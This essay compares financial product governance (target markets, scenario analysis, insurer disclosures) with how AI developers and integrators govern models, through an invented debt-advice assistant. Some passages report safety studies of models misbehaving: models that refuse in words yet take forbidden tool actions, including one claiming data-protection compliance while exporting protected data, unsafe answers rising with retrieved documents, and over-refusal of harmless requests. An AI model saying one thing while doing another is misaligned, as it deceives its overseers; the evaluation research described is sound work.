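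These conditions have changed. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes earlier OpenAI terms that prohibited using its services for tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The current clause is aimed at people who build or offer tools that advise others, so the condition falls on firms like the integrator and the lender. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required human review for high-stakes "decisions". The current text covers "actions", including transactions and submissions, which better suits models that can act as well as answer.

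An older version of Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review legal, medical or financial content before it reached consumers. A live chatbot could hardly meet that requirement, since a professional would have to approve every reply.

Developers can write more specific rules for a more specific product. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of health models, lists automated decisions in sensitive fields as prohibited and makes no exception there for human supervision. (The clause sits under a heading about misleading content, so its reach is uncertain.)

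### The policies beside ESMA's five headings

A usage policy covers some of what a target market covers, but unevenly. For type of client, Anthropic separates consumers from businesses, and OpenAI has rules to protect minors. Neither helps the lender decide which adults in arrears should use the assistant.

Requiring a licensed professional addresses users' lack of knowledge. It works like ESMA's recommendation to sell the structured product only with advice, so it is closer to a distribution strategy than to a description of customers.

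OpenAI's list of sensitive areas is the nearest equivalent to the criterion of ability to bear losses, but it sorts by field rather than by person. Bad advice might leave one borrower with a €12 late fee and cause another to lose her home, and both cases come under financial activities. OpenAI's policy doesn't cover risk tolerance. On objectives and needs, it forbids many aims but doesn't state any intended ones.

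The rules also differ in whom they protect. A negative target market protects the customer from an unsuitable product, while a ban on developing weapons protects everyone else from the customer. Usage policies contain both kinds of rule, and their conditions on advice and high-stakes actions most resemble product governance. Some prohibited uses would be dangerous whichever customer asked, and a developer can test for those without defining a target market.

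### A target market for the model and for the assistant

The table below applies ESMA's headings to the running example, and all its entries are invented. Risk tolerance here means willingness to accept errors, since users of an AI model mostly do not stake money on it directly.

| Heading | General model, written by the developer | Debt-advice assistant | Who can supply the assistant's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
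| Type of customer | Firms that build software, and adults who use the model directly | Adults who have missed a payment to this lender on a personal debt | Lender |
| Knowledge and experience | Able to check the answers, or working with someone who can | Can list their debts and income; need not know any law | Software firm, after testing with users |
| Ability to bear a mistake | Errors are cheap or easy to reverse | No court or eviction date in the next four weeks, so that an adviser has time to correct a mistake | Software firm sets the limit; lender or customer supplies the dates |
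| Tolerance of error | Accepts that answers vary and are sometimes wrong | Prefers an automated guide after the lender has offered a person | Lender |
| Objectives and needs | Writing, summarising, programming, answering questions | Wants to know which household debts to pay first under the law of one country | Software firm |
| Negative target market | People who would act on unchecked answers where health, home or liberty is at stake | People with business debts, people facing eviction, people too ill to manage their money, anyone seeking a new loan | Software firm for the limits of the legal material; lender for customers' circumstances |
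| Distribution strategy | Access for firms that accept the usage policy | In the lender's app, at times when staff can take over | Lender |

The developer's column has the faults that ASIC found in Australian fund documents. Its positive target market includes nearly everyone. Its negative target market, read literally, excludes many people who use such models every day, such as anyone who asks a chatbot about chest pain and acts on the reply. It also excludes the borrower in the running example, unless the developer adds that a downstream firm may serve her if it provides suitable checks. That addition would turn the entry into a condition, like those in the usage policies.

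The assistant's column excludes people that staff could identify. It follows ESMA's division of labour quite closely, with the software firm as the manufacturer and the lender as the distributor. Neither firm could fill in the column alone, because the software firm doesn't know who is ill and the lender doesn't know whether the legal material covers a debt to the tax office.

The lender has one conflict of interest that the table does not show. It is one of the creditors, so it has a reason to prefer an assistant that ranks the lender's loan near the top. The software firm, not the lender, should therefore set the principles for ranking debts.

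The developer can still write something more useful than its column in the table if it describes the model and leaves others to describe the customers. It can list the languages in which it has tested the model, the date after which the model has no knowledge of new laws, and the conversation length beyond which the model may drop its standing instructions. Similarly, the manufacturer of the structured product did not need to meet any investors to know that the product locks money away for six years, but every distributor could use that fact to work out whom to turn away. In the running example, if the developer had published a tested limit of 30 messages, the software firm would have had a reason to end each session there, ten messages before the assistant gave the wrong advice about the rent.

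### Whisper in hospitals

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 for anyone to download, turns recorded speech into text. It is much narrower than a model like GPT-3, but other firms can build it into products for many fields. In the accompanying document, OpenAI recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains, such as decision-making where inaccurate text could lead to seriously flawed outcomes.

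Clinicians nevertheless used Whisper for medical transcription. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper and adapted to medical language. The tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so nobody could later check the transcripts against them.

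Whisper sometimes adds sentences that no one spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested it on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of these were harmful, for example because they added violence or made false associations. The recordings did not come from medical appointments and the study did not test Nabla's adapted version, so the rate in hospitals may have been higher or lower. Even a much lower rate would produce many false entries across seven million visits.

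OpenAI released newer transcription models in March 2025 and reported lower error rates for them. Its current usage policy lists medicine among the areas where high-stakes actions need human review. But the policy governs the use of OpenAI's services, so it probably does not cover a copy of Whisper running on another firm's computers. Küspert and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers lose this kind of control over models they publish for download. Requiring human review also does not guarantee that the reviewer has anything to check against, since a doctor who reads a transcript after the recording is gone has only her memory of the appointment.

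Whisper's developer had publicly warned of the danger, which is more than many fund managers in ASIC's review had done. But financial law requires distributors to act on the manufacturer's definition, and firms deploying Whisper had no equivalent duty, so the warning was only advice.

### Whether excluded uses are the part that carries over

OpenAI once tried something closer to a full target market. The changelog in its policy records case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and, by that November, a list of uses the company would almost always approve and another of uses it disallowed. Firms had to have their applications reviewed. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It began looking for violations afterwards instead. The policy still lists prohibited uses but no longer lists approved ones.

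This history supports the view that stating excluded uses is the part of product governance a developer can adopt. A developer can exclude one use without predicting all the others. If it knows that its model invents text, it can rule out settings where invented text is dangerous, whoever the customers are. It can do this once for thousands of downstream firms, many of which would not find the problem themselves. EU law already gives such exclusions some legal effect, and the Commission's draft gives providers a reason to write them precisely.

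The main argument against this view is that a list of exclusions on its own permits whatever nobody thought to exclude. No developer's list includes debt advice in very long conversations, for example, and it could hardly have done so before someone noticed the problem. In finance, the negative target market accompanies a positive one, so a distributor that meets an unusual customer can still ask whether the manufacturer intended the product for someone like her.

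Exclusions also let a developer sell access to everyone and then blame the customer when a dangerous use that its terms rule out goes wrong. Bloomberg Government describes such terms as a way for developers to shift liability to users. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told the publication that people do have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. That is reasonable for someone who opens a general chatbot, but much less so for a borrower whose lender has offered her an AI debt adviser.

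The Commission's draft covers the crudest version of this tactic, in which a provider promotes a use that its terms forbid, but not the case where a developer sincerely discourages a use and takes no further action, as OpenAI did with Whisper.

Flat exclusions suit uses that are harmful whoever carries them out, such as developing weapons. They work badly in medicine, law and finance, where the same use can be valuable or dangerous depending on the safeguards around it. If developers banned debt advice, people in arrears would lose a service that many of them need, and some firms would offer it anyway. Allowing such uses on a condition is better, but only if the condition is specific. If the condition is "appropriate involvement" of a professional, the software firm has to guess what that means, much as Australian distributors had to guess what "potentially" meant.

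An exclusion would be more useful if the developer stated the weakness behind it and what a downstream firm must do to lift it. The developer might rule out consumer advice in conversations of more than 30 messages unless the integrator's own tests show that its product still follows its instructions beyond that length. Similarly, the trading platform in ESMA's example opens each use of an option only to clients who have met the requirements for that use. OpenAI already grants some partners similar exceptions to its prohibitions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions.

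## Testing before release and before deployment

A condition of use such as a 30-message limit is worth specifying only if someone has measured where the model starts to fail. Similarly, manufacturers of financial products test how a product would perform in adverse circumstances before it goes on sale.

### Scenario analysis in finance

Article 9(10) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2016), which fills in the details of MiFID II, requires the manufacturer to carry out a scenario analysis. The manufacturer must assess the risk that its product leaves customers badly off and the circumstances in which that could happen. The table applies the directive's four examples of bad conditions, with invented figures, to a six-year structured product whose return depends on three share prices, taken from ESMA's guidelines.

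| Bad condition | Example | What €10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Markets deteriorate | The technology share falls by 60 percent | €4,000 |
| The manufacturer, or another firm the product depends on, gets into financial difficulty | The bank that owes the payment fails and its creditors recover nothing | €0 |
| The product does not become commercially viable | Few people buy it, and the manufacturer winds it up after two years at its value on that day | €8,500 |
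| Demand is much higher than expected | The manufacturer's own purchases push up all three starting prices by 5 percent; the shares end 10 percent above their earlier price | €10,476 instead of €11,000 |

If a product's value reacts strongly to bad conditions, ESMA suggests limiting it to clients with a higher risk tolerance. The manufacturer can also state the largest share of their assets that clients should invest. Suppose the target clients can afford to lose 5 percent of their savings, which is €2,500 for someone with €50,000. If falling share prices could cause a loss of at most 60 percent, she can invest up to €4,167 (€2,500 divided by 0.6), or about 8 percent of her savings. But if the bank's failure could wipe out the whole investment, the limit drops to €2,500, or 5 percent, so a manufacturer that considered only share prices would set it too high.

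The severity of each scenario also matters. This product loses money only when a share falls by more than half, so a manufacturer that tested a 45 percent fall would find no loss, while a 55 percent fall would cost the investor €5,500. The directive does not specify how severe the scenarios should be, and ESMA found in its 2021 review that firms' analyses differed.

The manufacturer can do these calculations because a formula determines what the product pays. A model developer has no such formula, so it has to run the model and look at the answers. Those answers depend on everything in the model's input, including instructions, documents and earlier messages that other firms and users supply. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each firm should take on the risk assessments for which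 it has enough information and capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. The opportunity to develop the capability also counts, so a firm could not avoid a task just because it had never learned how to do it.

### What a developer can test without knowing the use

A developer can test what its model is capable of, such as writing working malware, and which requests the model refuses. The developer does not need to know about the debt-advice assistant to run either test.

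Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

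Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of these models, not to AI systems. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the AI; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and reassess the model until every risk is acceptable. The assessment methods are still developing. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, recommends a tiered approach that reserves the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for certain models.

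Suppose someone asks the debt-advice assistant for help making a nerve agent. The software firm can instruct the assistant to discuss only debt, but a determined user may get around that instruction. A user who fails can try other products built on the same model, and needs only one weak product to succeed. The software firm probably employs no chemist who could judge whether an answer was dangerous. The developer can hire one and test the model once for all the firms that deploy it.

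Manufacturers of financial products have a similar duty, whatever the target market. Before launching a product, they must consider whether it could threaten the stability or orderly functioning of financial markets. This duty protects people who never buy the product, just as testing whether a model helps with weapons protects people who never use the model.

A developer that tests only the bare model could miss a dangerous capability, because tools and extra computing time can make a model more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an appendix to the code that requires evaluations to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. The developer might therefore give the model tools, adjust its instructions or train it further before testing.

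A developer testing only for the four compulsory risks would not check whether its model puts rent before credit cards. The software firm has to check that, and can test the finished assistant with its real instructions, legal material and budget calculator. The lender can go further and watch some of its own customers use it. Much of this extra work would be unnecessary if the model's good behaviour in the developer's tests carried over to every product, and researchers have tested whether it does.

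### Adding documents

Many applications search a store of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. The debt-advice assistant uses this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, to consult repayment law. A model that works from reliable documents might seem safer than one that relies on memory.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently when given documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3 percent to 9.2 percent.

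Only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets of paragraphs included a harmful answer, so dangerous information in Wikipedia seems unlikely to be the full explanation. To test this, An and colleagues separated the results by whether the documents were harmless. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
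| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading a pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from knowledge gained in training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers direct questions but does not fully carry over to summarising sources. Gemma's apparent safety was misleading because it was bad at finding information in the documents and also refused 22 percent of harmless questions.

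These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later studies have found a more complicated pattern. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested eight models on 320 harmful requests, using real web pages that ranged from warnings against the behaviour to instructions for it. Even the pages that argued against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by an average of 25 percent compared with no page. The way the software delivered the page also affected the answers, which averaged 2.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 when the model fetched the page and answered in one step, and 2.44 when it fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards. The integrator chooses how the page is delivered, and a developer testing the model alone would not see the effect of that choice.

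In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes more carefully. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, or with unrelated documents. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the document contained the answer. Harmless documents on the same topic clearly increased harm in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Unrelated documents produced the safest results, so longer input alone does not explain the problem.

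Harmless documents therefore do not make every model unsafe. But Qwen went from third safest of the five models without documents to least safe with documents on the topic, and nobody could have predicted that from the first result.

### Adding tools and instructions

If the debt-advice assistant can also set up payments, a refusal in words is not enough, because it may still set up the payment. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models from early 2026 in six regulated fields, including finance. They gave the models simulated tools and tried to get them to take forbidden actions, mostly through manipulation but sometimes through plain requests. The models sometimes refused in words and took the forbidden action anyway. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it retrieved and exported the protected data.

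With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden actions in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models. Much of Claude's lead came from using no tools in most runs. In runs where they did use a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden actions only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

The application's instructions had a large effect on the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 31 percent of runs with the ordinary instructions, 73 percent with an added paragraph about checking authorisation, and 16 percent with a paragraph encouraging it to use tools. A developer that published only one of these figures would mislead a software firm that used different wording. Even with the safety paragraph, the six models refused in words but still attempted the action in 219 runs, about 5 percent. Separate software that blocked forbidden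 actions reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted those actions about as often as they did without it.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in five open models, tested with 2,304 prompts from finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe action when the model had tools. The wording may account for some of the gap, because the chat prompts did not mention tools and the prompts used with tools named specific ones. A safety reminder cut the rate of unsafe actions from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3.

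*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports tests on 13 models in which instructions mainly changed how readily a model refused. They had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it told safe requests from unsafe ones. If a software firm writes stricter instructions for a debt-advice assistant, the assistant might therefore also refuse to explain bankruptcy to someone who needs to know about it. The firm has to test whether the assistant refuses safe requests as well as whether it answers unsafe ones.

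The deploying firm also has to repeat the tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that small changes to an application's instructions can affect unrelated behaviour, and that a firm that doesn't repeat its tests learns of this only when users report it. Further training on a firm's own data can also weaken a model's safety.

### Adding people

Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model helps with something harmful. The borrower in the running example asks a reasonable question, which debt to pay first, and the danger is that the model answers it badly.

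The closest evidence comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some could use one of three AI models, and the rest could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, a lower rate than in the group without them.

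Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Some users did not adopt the model's correct suggestions. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam-style questions did not predict these failures. Patients simulated by another AI model did better than the real people and only weakly predicted the real people's results. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. But more knowledge alone would not solve the problem, since these models could already produce most of the right answers.

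A borrower could similarly ask about her credit cards and never mention that she is behind on her rent. The software firm can write test conversations in which users leave things out, but it has to guess what real borrowers will omit. The lender can invite a few dozen customers in arrears to try the assistant, with a debt adviser checking each answer before anyone acts on it.

### How far to rely on the developer's results

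The developer's tests still help a software firm choose a model. An and colleagues found that models mostly kept the same safety ranking when given documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had very low rates of unsafe answers in every setting. But the Qwen result shows that a ranking can change, and even a reliable ranking would not measure how often a particular application fails.

Attacks that work on the bare model do not reliably work on the finished product either. An and colleagues searched for wordings that made the bare Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. Most of these attacks failed once the model was given documents, although the model was less safe overall. A developer could block every attack it had found on the bare model and still miss the ones that work on the finished product.

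The software firm can therefore reasonably rely on the developer to assess whether the model contains the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent. But the firm should not treat the developer's refusal rates as evidence about its own assistant, which has different instructions, documents and tools. Developers should publish the set-up they used for each test so that firms can see how far their own set-ups differ.

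Developers could do more of this testing without knowing how each deployer will use their models. Thousands of applications use document stores, tools and long conversations, and a developer can test its model with typical versions of each. Developers have a strong reason to run such tests on questions about weapons. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, radiological weapons, explosives and chemical weapons were among the subjects on which harmful answers increased most when the model had a document containing the answer. The developer should be responsible for those risks even when another firm supplies the document.

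The same approach would not work for the quality of debt advice, because somebody first has to decide what counts as a bad answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left specialised advice out of their test because it is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context. An and colleagues point out that a system built on legal statutes may be right to answer legal questions, although their test would count this as unsafe. The software firm knows which country's law applies and which debts should come first, so it can write the correct answers.

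### Can small firms test?

The main objection to giving downstream firms this duty is that many would do it badly. A small lender may employ nobody who knows how to test an AI model. Automated judges, which make large tests affordable, agreed only moderately with one another in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study. Developers' terms can also restrict testing. The same researchers tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms and might have led to a ban.

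Small test samples can also miss rare but serious mistakes. If an assistant makes no serious mistake in 300 realistic test conversations, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. For a lender with 20,000 customers in arrears, that could still mean bad advice for up to 200 people. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 conversations without a serious mistake.

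Running the tests is cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira, two independent researchers, paid about $120 in model fees for more than 17,000 runs. That excludes the labour of designing the scenarios and checking the scoring, which would probably cost a small firm more.

Firms can share the work of testing. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public chatbots before release. The testers sent each chatbot messages and judged the replies, so they did not need access to the model's inner workings. They used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The two chatbots responded quite differently because of their configuration and context. The agency then began building a central testing platform for all its teams.

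A trade body or regulator could run something similar for lenders. Its tests would need to cover multi-turn conversations, which the Singapore tests did not yet do, so they would have missed the fault in the running example. Goh and colleagues worry that application testing could shift the burden away from model developers, and they stress that it should supplement the developer's tests, not replace them.

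In the running example, the software firm can test the assistant once for all the lenders that buy it. Each lender then only has to check that the tests covered customers like its own and run a short trial. Developers can help by allowing safety tests that their terms would otherwise prohibit. If a lender can neither test the assistant nor get convincing results from the software firm, it can still narrow the target market, as a manufacturer does after a bad scenario analysis. It could let trained staff use the assistant to prepare for calls but keep it away from customers until there is better evidence.

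## Passing information to the next firm

A test result protects customers only if it reaches a firm that can act on it. In the running example, the developer never told the software firm about its model's fault in long conversations. UK insurers have had to pass this kind of information to distributors since 2018, and the regulator has checked what they sent.

### What a UK insurer must tell its distributors

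Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules require an insurance manufacturer to give distributors all appropriate information about the product, its approval process and its target market. This includes the product's main features, risks and costs, a suggested distribution strategy, and anything that might create a conflict of interest harmful to the customer. The information must be clear, complete and up to date, and it must enable distributors to understand the target market and identify customers whom the product does not suit.

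Since October 2021, manufacturers of general insurance (such as motor and home policies) and of protection policies (such as life cover) have also had to assess whether each product gives fair value. Value here means the relationship between the total price and the quality of what the customer gets. The manufacturer should tell distributors what value it intends the product to give and which customers are unlikely to get it. It should also tell them about any ways they may affect value that its assessment does not fully cover.

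That effect can be large. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out £20 in claims on each travel policy and spends £10 on running it. If a website sells the policy and keeps £10, the customer pays £40 and half of that goes on claims. If a travel agent sells it and keeps £30, the customer pays £60 and only a third goes on claims. To judge the policy's value, the insurer needs to know what the agent keeps, and the agent needs the insurer's figures.

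The distributor also has a duty to obtain this information. Under the FCA's *PROD 4.3 Distribution of insurance products*, it must have arrangements for doing so and for understanding the product, the target market and the outcome of the value assessment. If the UK rules for manufacturers do not apply to the firm that made the product, the distributor must still take all reasonable steps to get the same information. It must also work out how its pay affects the product's value. If the information never arrives, both firms may have broken the rules.

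### What the regulator found in 2024

The FCA's *Product Oversight and Governance thematic review* (TR24/2, 2024) covered 28 manufacturers and 39 distributors. The manufacturers varied in size and were broadly representative of the market. The 22 general insurers among them accounted for more than half of UK home, motor, pet and travel products. The FCA examined 56 products from the manufacturer's side and 47 of those from the distributor's side as well, looking at one distributor for each. The manufacturers sold the other nine directly. The FCA analysed the firms' documents and met some of them to check its understanding.

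The FCA's review followed the same product through two firms, so it shows more about how information passes between firms than ESMA's or ASIC's checks do. But the FCA did not itself assess the products' value, and it mostly used words like "many" and "some" to describe how common a fault was.

Few products had a target market statement that fully met the FCA's expectations. Some motor insurers described their target market as "anyone who owns a car as it's a legal requirement". A particular policy may not cover every type of vehicle or driver, even though the law requires drivers to have insurance. The FCA compiled an example of a better statement from its sample and listed the vaguer wording it had seen on the same points.

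| Subject | Vaguer wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No limit mentioned, although the policy had one | 25 to 79 |
| Licence | Not mentioned, although the cover was invalid without one | Full UK or EU licence, or a provisional one |
| Motoring convictions | "A low number" of minor ones, or not mentioned | No more than one in the last five years |
| Claims where the driver was at fault | "A low number" in the last three years, or not mentioned | No more than two in the last three years |
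| Criminal convictions | Not mentioned, although they ruled out cover | None unspent |

The better statement also lists people who would not get the intended value, including owners of electric vehicles, taxi drivers and anyone who wants an excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) of less than £1,000. A distributor can easily turn each of these points into a question for customers. The insurer needed no research to write them, because they are its conditions for accepting drivers.

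For the same reason, even the better statement is clearer about who the insurer will cover than about who will benefit. For example, the policy includes breakdown cover, which a driver who meets every condition may already have through her bank.

Other statements left out facts that mattered more. One private medical policy excluded existing conditions, but its target market did not reflect this. An income protection policy was aimed at anyone in paid employment, including people who already had similar cover from their employer. Its statement even allowed distributors to sell to people outside that group. Distributors mostly used statements that matched the manufacturer's, so any gaps in the manufacturer's statement were likely to appear in theirs too.

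Value assessments were often just as weak. Many manufacturers had not properly considered the total price, and fewer than five could adequately justify what distributors earned. One firm decided that a product might be poor value only if less than 20 percent of premiums went on claims. The figures for its products ranged from 20 to 60 percent, so none fell below the threshold. Some firms compared their products only with those of competitors, which would not reveal poor value across the whole market. Firms that found problems seldom suspended, withdrew or changed the product, although one cut the price of a motor add-on after finding that it paid out less than expected.

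Most distributors told the FCA that manufacturers had sent them everything they needed, but the FCA often disagreed. Some manufacturers had sent only an email confirming that they had carried out a value assessment. Others published their general method on a website and told distributors that the product offered fair value in line with it. Most manufacturers left out other relevant information, such as what the customer paid for distribution. Fewer than five gave adequate information about how distribution affected the product's overall value.

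Better information was available. Guidance from the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2022) suggested that insurers start by giving distributors value measures for the specific product, particularly where insurers already collected the data for the regulator. Some manufacturers in the review did much more, sending a full assessment with the policy's exclusions and the steps to take if a problem appeared.

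### Why distributors kept selling

The FCA was concerned that many distributors had kept selling products despite these gaps. Under its rules, a distributor must not sell a product if it does not understand the outcome of the value assessment.

The regulator had already seen the problems that rule could cause. It surveyed 96 firms in February 2022 and was disappointed by how unprepared they were. Many manufacturers had scheduled their value assessments for the last three months before the 30 September deadline, which left distributors little time to study them. The FCA's letter *Product Governance and Fair Value* (2022), sent that July, let distributors sell existing products for another three months without understanding the assessment, if they could show that it had reached them too late and that they had done their own part of the work. The FCA explained that withdrawing the products would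 cause customers significant harm. Drivers who could not renew their motor insurance, for example, would be unable to drive legally.

That permission ended on 1 January 2023, so it does not explain later sales. More likely, distributors did not realise what was missing. Most had no adequate process for getting the information, and a firm that has never seen a proper value assessment may think an email is enough.

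Distributors also probably had little to gain by asking, although the review does not discuss their motives. They most often lacked information about the effect of their own commission, and a full answer might have shown that they were charging too much. A few distributors did refuse to sell products they considered poor value. One told the manufacturer, but the FCA found no evidence that the manufacturer had considered the warning. That distributor lost the sales, and customers could still buy the product elsewhere.

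### What a model developer must tell an integrator

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on model developers. Article 53 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*) requires them to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which authorities receive on request, covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The second is for integrators and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, should allow them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

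The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what the integrators' set must include. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use its *Model Documentation Form*, which shows who should receive each item. The table lists what the software firm in the running example would get and what it would still need to know.

| Item in Annex XII | What the form provides | What the software firm still lacks |
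|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and the types of system the model can go into | Either intended or restricted uses, in about 200 words; suitable or unsuitable types of system, in up to 300 | Whether anyone has tested the model on debt advice |
| Acceptable use policy | A link or a copy, or a note that there is none | How the developer interprets vague conditions |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Dates of first release and EU release; a list of channels | The date after which the model knows of no new laws |
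| Interaction with outside hardware and software; relevant software versions | Hardware and software needed to use the model | How reliably the model uses the budget calculator |
| Architecture and number of parameters | A general description, in about 20 words; a size range, such as 100 to 500 billion | Nothing it is likely to need |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Text, images, audio or video, with a maximum size for each | The conversation length at which the model starts to drop its instructions |
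| Licence | The type of licence, or the terms of access | Whether the developer will permit safety tests that its terms prohibit |
| Technical means of integration | Instructions, infrastructure and tools, in about 100 words | How much the wording of instructions changes the model's behaviour |
| Training, testing and validation data | Type and source of the data, mostly as tick boxes; how the developer cleaned it, in about 300 words | Whether the data covered repayment law in the borrower's country |

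Most of these items help an engineer connect the model to a product, but few help the software firm decide whether borrowers can rely on it. The form has no field for test results. Its field for the subjects, regions and languages that the data covered could show whether the data included much of the relevant law, but only the authorities receive that entry.

The entry on intended uses could easily be as broad as "anyone who owns a car". The form's examples include "variety of natural language tasks", which covers almost everything a language model does. A developer may also describe only the uses it restricts.

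The maximum input size could even mislead the software firm. Suppose the developer reports a maximum of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 150,000 English words. Forty messages between a borrower and the assistant might come to 6,000 words. On paper the conversation is nowhere near the limit, although the assistant has already started giving the wrong advice about the rent. A more useful entry would be that the model followed its standing instructions in 990 of 1,000 test conversations of 30 messages, but in only 870 of 1,000 conversations of 40 messages. (These figures are invented too.)

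Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, takes a more favourable view. He compares the required documentation to model cards, short reports that normally cover a model's performance, its known risks and the ways it can fail, and argues that a standard format ensures integrators get what they need. But Annex XII lists none of these three things. Teichmann also acknowledges that the arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the developer's documentation.

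The software firm can ask the developer for more information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers that sign it to publish contact details for such requests. They must also provide, normally within 14 days, any further information that an integrator needs for a good understanding of the model's relevant capabilities and limitations. This is the most useful part of the arrangement for the software firm, but the firm has to know what to ask. Its tests of the assistant in short exchanges had succeeded, so it had no reason to ask about long ones. It would do better to ask about every known fault that could affect a consumer chatbot.

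Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU law already requires that kind of disclosure when a firm turns another company's system into a high-risk one. Adding "known limitations and failure modes" to Annex XII would extend the duty to models behind products that are not high-risk, such as the debt-advice assistant.

Article 53 also does not require the integrator to obtain or read the documents, whereas UK law does require this of insurance distributors. The software firm could therefore build the assistant without opening them. The lender has no right to the documents under Article 53, because it is a deployer and does not integrate the model into anything, so it has to rely on what the software firm tells it. Developers of open-source models do not have to give integrators these documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

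### What companies disclose in practice

No regulator has published a review like TR24/2 for AI, but researchers have measured what companies make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people obtain and use it. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices and collected the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

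| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

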